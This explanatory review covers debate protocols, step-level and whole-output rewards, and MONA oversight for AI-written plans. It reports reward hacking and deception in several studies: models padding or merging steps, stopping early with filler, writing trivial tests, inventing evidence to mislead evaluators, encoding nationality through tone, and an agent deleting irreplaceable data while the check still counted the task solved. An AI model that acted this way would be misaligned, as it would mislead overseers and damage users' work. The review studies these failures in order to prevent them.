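*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a protocol called doubly-efficient debate, in which one AI writes out its entire reasoning in steps that a person could judge, a second AI points to one step, and a person checks it. This single check is enough if the second AI can find the error, so the amount of human work stays the same however long the reasoning is. But an AI may reach its answer by shortcuts that no person can follow, and writing them out in full could take far too many steps. If the AIs expand only the parts they disagree about, one of the unexpanded parts can be false without either AI knowing which, so the second AI may again be unable to point to the error.

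The same article proposes letting the opponent set test questions of the same kind, whose answers it already knows. In the RSA example, the opponent could multiply two secret primes and ask whether the smaller one is above or below X. A debater who fails the test could not have known that its original claims were true. The article notes that this works for some problems but not others.

This test could be adapted to plan reviews by planting conflicts in plans similar to the hospital's and counting how many a critic finds. If half of such plans contain a conflict and the critic finds 95% of those conflicts, the chance that a plan has one falls from 50% to about 5% when the critic reports nothing. If the critic finds only 5%, it falls just to 49%. The planted conflicts would have to be as hard to spot as natural ones.

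Prover-estimator debate, a protocol from 2025, removes the need to locate the error. The prover divides its claim into smaller claims, and the estimator gives each one a probability. The prover then challenges one estimate as too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim until it reaches something a person can judge. If one of 100 claims is false and neither side can identify it, the estimator can give every claim 99%. The prover can't gain by disputing any of these estimates, because it can't detect an error in them. The argument needs all 100 claims, so a 1% doubt about each is enough to keep it from establishing its conclusion.

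The guarantee that an honest prover can win assumes stability, meaning that small changes in the estimates don't overturn the conclusion. The 100-step argument isn't stable, because lowering the probability of each step from 100% to 99% lowers that of the conclusion from 100% to 37%. An argument from three independent pieces of evidence, any of which would be enough, is stable. If each piece is 90% reliable, the conclusion is 99.9% certain, and lowering each to 89% reduces that certainty by less than 0.1 percentage points.

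Critics answer that the protocol can reject obfuscated false arguments but doesn't distinguish them from true ones that are equally long and fragile. A judge could always have rejected every argument that might be obfuscated, but the difficulty was to avoid also rejecting sound conclusions that have no simpler support. Supporters hope that such conclusions are rare, or that honest experts can usually find independent evidence for them. Nobody knows how often this is true, because later experiments with human judges have mostly been too small or too shallow to reveal the problem.

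Plans tend to be fragile because several parts must all work, as with the hospital's backup, copying and switch. Safeguards such as a rollback make a plan more stable. If the rollback works, an error in the copying no longer ruins everything, which is also why a flaw in the rollback matters so much.

### A verdict without a location

The evidence favours whole-output judgments for flaws that a reviewer can detect but not locate. An administrator who has seen many migrations fail may be right to reject the hospital's plan before anyone has found the conflict, and a failed rehearsal is an even stronger reason to reject it. In both cases, a reviewer who could only mark individual steps would have to guess which ones to mark or say nothing.

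Acting on such guesses can do harm. Shen and colleagues estimated that restarting an agent whenever a judge marked a mistake would lower its success rate by 3 to 8 percentage points, whereas restarting it at the point chosen from their measurements would raise the rate from 44% to 57%. Part of the loss came from false alarms, since the two newest judges each found a "mistake" in 8 of 10 successful runs.

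Those false alarms are also a reason to be wary of whole-output verdicts from AI critics. Rahman and colleagues found that judging whether a run had failed was easier than finding the first mistake, but all six models were biased toward either condemning good runs or missing real failures. A passing result can be misleading too. In one of their runs, the agent freed disk space by deleting the only copy of an experiment that had taken weeks. The automatic check still counted the task as solved, though a reviewer could have marked the deletion at once.

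Reviewers could therefore give a verdict on the whole plan and add marks only where they can defend them. The form should let them link two or more steps that conflict. It could also accept a vague answer, such as "something in the rollback", when they only suspect a flaw, since the Who&When results suggest that critics can often find the right area even when they can't find the right step.

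## What happens when a model is trained hard on each signal

A reward model can be good at comparing plans and still be a bad guide for training, because the plans it compares are usually ones that a model would write anyway. Training pushes the model toward whatever scores highest, including strange plans that the reward model overrates. Step scores, whole-plan verdicts and written critiques can all be exploited like this, though the loopholes differ.

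### Adding up the scores for steps

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained a process reward model on PRM800K, OpenAI's dataset of human step labels. When this model chose among 1,024 solutions to each MATH problem, it picked a correct one 62.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% for a single attempt and 57.4% for the most common answer. But when the researchers used its scores as training rewards in the usual way, training collapsed after 25 updates.

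Reinforcement learning normally credits a step with the sum of all rewards from that step onwards, whereas the selection test ranked solutions roughly by their worst step. Suppose a reward model gives each sound step of a plan 0.8 and a faulty one −0.6, and the model being trained can write three easy steps but struggles with a hard one.

| Plan | Step scores | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three easy steps and a faulty hard one | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, −0.6 | 1.8 | −0.6 |
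| The same, plus five harmless steps such as "Confirm progress with the team" | eight at 0.8, one at −0.6 | 5.8 | −0.6 |
| The easy steps only | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| The hard step repaired, with a cautious score | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.5 | 2.9 | 0.5 |

The sum rewards padding the faulty plan twice as much as repairing it, and it rewards leaving out the hard step more than trying it and failing. The minimum removes the reward for padding but increases the incentive to stop early, because the plan without its hard step now scores higher than the repaired one.

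Cheng and colleagues' method credits step t with

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

where r_i is the score of step i, n is the number of steps and w is the position of the worst one. In the first plan in the table, all four steps get −0.6. Summation would give them 1.8, 1.0, 0.2 and −0.6, so training would encourage the easy steps even though the plan fails. In one of the paper's examples, the easy steps were remarks about how to approach a problem. Summation made those remarks more likely and the attempted solution less likely, which teaches a model to discuss problems without solving them.

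Cheng and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 MATH problems. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, averaged over five benchmarks. The figures for trained models come from the best checkpoint, except for the summation result.

| Training reward | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 39.5 |
| Step scores, summed | About 30 after 80 updates |
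| Step scores, minimum | 49.3 |
| Answer check only | 48.3 |
| Step scores, minimum, plus an answer check on a tenth of the problems | 53.3 |

The paper's individual scores for the minimum average 48.3, not 49.3, so step scores and answer checks performed equally well on average. On one benchmark, step scores reached the same accuracy as answer checks with about 30% as many updates. Nearly all of the combined reward's lead comes from one benchmark, AMC23, so the lead is less secure than it looks. On the other two models, the combination beat the better single reward by two to three points.

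Using the minimum step score instead of the sum delayed reward hacking but didn't prevent it. By update 270, the model trained on step scores alone had begun to stop early for reward, answering "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The process reward model scores each step without access to what follows, so it gave these remarks high scores even though no solution followed. The same thing happened in every experiment that relied on step scores alone. Checking the answers to a tenth of the problems prevented it when the researchers used the minimum, but training with the sum collapsed even with those checks. Training on plans would need a similar check that each plan does the whole job.

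A model can also exploit its freedom to decide where one step ends and the next begins. In another version of the experiment, the formula penalized solutions with more steps, and the model learned to write everything as one enormous step. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, tested a reward that includes the share of steps judged correct:

$$r = 0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y$$

When the reward includes the share of steps judged correct, a model can raise that share without fixing any errors. If nine of ten steps are correct, adding ten trivial steps raises the share from 0.90 to 0.95. Merging all the work into one step raises it to 1 if the judge overlooks the error. In training runs, models both split solutions into trivial steps and collapsed them into one. For the main results, the judge examined every step, but only its final verdict on the whole solution, 1 or 0, served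 as the reward. This brought average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks to 47.4%, compared with 43.9% for training with an answer key.

Adding up step rewards is safer when each step is rewarded for how much it changes quality rather than given a separate score. In SWE-MILE, the software method that reran the tests after every edit, the changes in test progress add up to the difference between the original program and the final one, so pointless edits in between add nothing. Jia and colleagues' proof about rewarding changes in the chance of success also supports this. But a written plan has no tests to rerun, so its steps are likely to get separate scores, which a model can accumulate by adding steps.

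### Agents that go through the motions

Agents trained in 2026 show similar problems. *T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter agent to work at a command line for 300 turns or more. A pass-or-fail reward had never lifted the agent above its starting point. The team then rewarded the number of checks the finished work passed, and success on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 49.4% to 64.0%. Each task comes with its own checks, so the agent can't create more by taking more turns. Even so, the team removed tasks with weak checks and monitored the length of the runs, in case the agent found ways to collect reward without doing the work. In experiments with a smaller model, the number of turns grew out of control.

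Rewarding good working habits encourages a model to imitate them superficially. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) gives the example of an AI judge that rewards repeated attempts to fix a program and test it again. An agent can satisfy this judge by running the same test command several times. To counter this, the paper uses separate automatic checks for patterns such as repeated commands or commands that do nothing. Each action gets −1 if it matches one of these patterns and 0 otherwise. Because this signal never goes above 0, an agent can't accumulate reward from it. But the agent can avoid every penalty by doing nothing, so another reward has to make finishing the task worthwhile. A model writing a plan might similarly add "Verify that this step succeeded" after every step without saying how.

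Tests of the finished product have a related weakness. *SpecBench* (2026) measures how far coding agents' apparent success exceeds their real success, and finds that this gap grows with the size of the program, reaching 100 percentage points among tasks of more than 25,000 lines. It attributes this to connections between features multiplying much faster than tests of individual features. The gap was smaller for more capable models but did not disappear. Testing each step of the hospital plan separately would likewise miss the log conflict.

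### Learning to look right

When people judge the whole output by reading it, a model can raise its reward by becoming more convincing. The best-known attempt to measure this is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024), where RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.

The study trained two models with 7 billion parameters. One answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run tests on it. For questions, the training reward came from a model based either on general preferences between chatbot answers or on human judgments of similar arguments. For programs, the reward depended on whether the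 code passed the two easiest tests, because evaluators tended to write only a few simple tests.

| Task and training reward | Evaluators' error rate, before → after training | Wrong outputs judged right, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

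Evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more outputs after training, although the models were hardly more accurate. In the second row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence, such as statistics, to support wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code that passed the three to five tests evaluators thought of.

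Later work has weakened this evidence considerably. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the study's code and reran part of it. They found that the reward model never received the passage, and that the model being trained received so little of it that 86% to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer. Neither model had the information needed to identify the right answer to those questions, so training could reward little except persuasiveness. When the researchers supplied the full passages, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

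They then cut the passages again but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text was not the only cause of the original result. They tested only the set-up in the first row of the table and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. They also note that the programming task's 384-token output limit may have encouraged dense code.

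Wen and colleagues replied, in a response included in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, that many developers cut long inputs. They said they had also withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate judges who have no time to check a long source. That makes their study a poor guide to feedback from careful reviewers but more relevant to long plans, because someone who approves a 50-page plan after skimming it also lacks most of the information needed to judge it.

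Other experiments had similar results. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training on feedback raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%. In a test with shopping advice, it also increased all four kinds of misleading language the paper measured, such as vague wording and unverified claims. In a human study, *RLHS* (2025) found that people's satisfaction with a model trained on immediate ratings fell sharply once they learned how their purchases had turned out. To address this, *RLHS* shows raters a simulated outcome before they rate the answer. For the hospital, that would mean rehearsing the plan before asking the manager for a score.

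It isn't known whether marking faults would protect reviewers from being misled. Wen and colleagues asked reviewers only whether each output was correct, and suggest testing more detailed feedback. Having to find a fault could make reviewers read more carefully, but a model that learns to hide its faults will also receive fewer marks.

Written critiques seem to slow over-optimization, since Ye and Benton's reward model trained on full critiques was much less prone to it than the one trained only on scores. But critiques do not remove the incentive to persuade, because a plausible but flawed plan can mislead a critic too.

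### Approving each step in advance

There is also a safety argument for rewarding steps, which holds even if step labels are not more informative. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, addresses schemes that need several actions to succeed. Suppose the hospital asks an agent to design the rehearsal first and then write the plan. The agent designs a rehearsal that tests the rollback only on day 1, then writes a plan that deletes the logs after 7 days. The rehearsal is a valid test of day 1, and the plan passes it. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards the agent for the weak rehearsal because it made it easier for the plan to pass, even if no reviewer notices the connection.

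MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The optimization is myopic, or short-sighted, because each action is trained only on its own reward. The approval is far-sighted because an overseer, who may be a person or an AI system, forecasts how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. Training proceeds as follows:

1. The agent takes one action, such as designing the rehearsal.
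2. The overseer judges the action and predicts how much it will help, without waiting for the result.
3. Training makes the action more or less probable according to that judgment.
4. The agent takes the next action, whose reward has no effect on how training treats the earlier one.

If T is the last step, the two methods train the action at step t to maximize

$$\text{ordinary: } \sum_{j=t}^{T} r_j \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r_t^{I} + r_t^{A}$$

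where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the overseer's approval. An agent trained with MONA gains nothing at step t by making a later reward easier to obtain, unless the overseer thinks that the action is a good idea.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this with Gemini 1.5 Flash on a programming task very similar to the rehearsal example. The model first wrote ten test cases for a problem, and an AI judge rewarded it for tests that were valid and correct, whether or not they covered the problem well. The model then wrote a program and was rewarded for the share of its own tests that passed. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write tests that all had the same correct output, which made them trivial to pass. It earned high rewards in training but did badly on hidden tests. With MONA, its training rewards were lower but it did better on the hidden tests. The researchers ran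 each method ten times.

The experiment was artificial. It had only two steps, and the researchers told the model it was a bad programmer so that training would have something to improve. Still, it demonstrates the mechanism clearly because both methods used the same rewards.

The overseer's approval must not depend on what happens later. In another experiment, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan using only the summary. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to convey nationality through tone, for example by describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. MONA prevented this when a judge assessed the summary itself, but not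 when approval was based on the decision a fixed copy of the model made from the summary.

This rules out some of the step labels that are easiest to produce, such as those in Math-Shepherd and SWE-MILE, which let later results influence the reward for earlier steps. It also conflicts with the advice in *RLHS* to show raters an outcome first. A simulated outcome helps a rater recognize flattery, but it is risky if the model can influence the simulation, as it could if it had designed the hospital's rehearsal. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) has since reproduced a third experiment, in which an agent blocks a camera to collect a reward twice, and has begun to test approval from a trained model.

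### The price of foresight

MONA doesn't teach an agent plans whose advantages the overseer can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues' example is "Move 37", which DeepMind's program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players first thought it was a blunder and later recognized it as brilliant, so an overseer would probably not have approved it in advance. Similarly, an agent would get no reward for proposing an odd order of steps that halved the hospital's downtime if no administrator could see why it would work.

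The agent can still become better than its overseer, because recognizing a good idea is easier than having one. A stronger forecaster, such as a research team or a prediction market, would allow more ambitious plans. But traders in such a market might notice a hidden scheme, predict that it will earn a high reward, and so cause the overseer to approve it. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, in which people could still detect and correct reward hacking.

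MONA also does not prevent single-step reward hacking. The agent still has an incentive to make each action look good to the overseer, which is the problem Wen and colleagues tried to measure. If a model writes a whole plan at once and receives one score, the plan counts as a single step and MONA changes nothing. Developers have to divide the work into pieces that the overseer can judge accurately.

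MONA's safety benefit is separate from how much a model learns from an hour of review. In Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, the ordinary agent and the MONA agent received the same step rewards, and only the ordinary agent learned the scheme. Step labels therefore don't prevent such schemes if training adds them up over the whole plan. MONA even loses some information, because later results can't correct the reward for an earlier step. A developer might accept slower learning in exchange for an agent with no incentive to pursue schemes that its overseer doesn't understand.

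For the same reason, the overseer has to consider the whole plan. An overseer who looks only at step 2 of the hospital plan will see that deleting logs after 7 days saves disk space, and approve it. In ordinary training, enough failed rehearsals would make that deletion less likely. Under MONA, a failed rehearsal affects only the last action, so the model keeps deleting logs as long as the overseer approves. The overseer must know at step 2 that the hospital wants to be able to roll back for 30 days. One way to arrange this would be for the agent to write an outline first and the overseer to approve it as a whole.

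The forecasts don't have to be perfect. In the camera experiment, even very noisy approval could produce the desired behaviour if training also included rewards from a few steps ahead. But that noise was random, whereas an overseer who never thinks about logs will make the same mistake on every plan.
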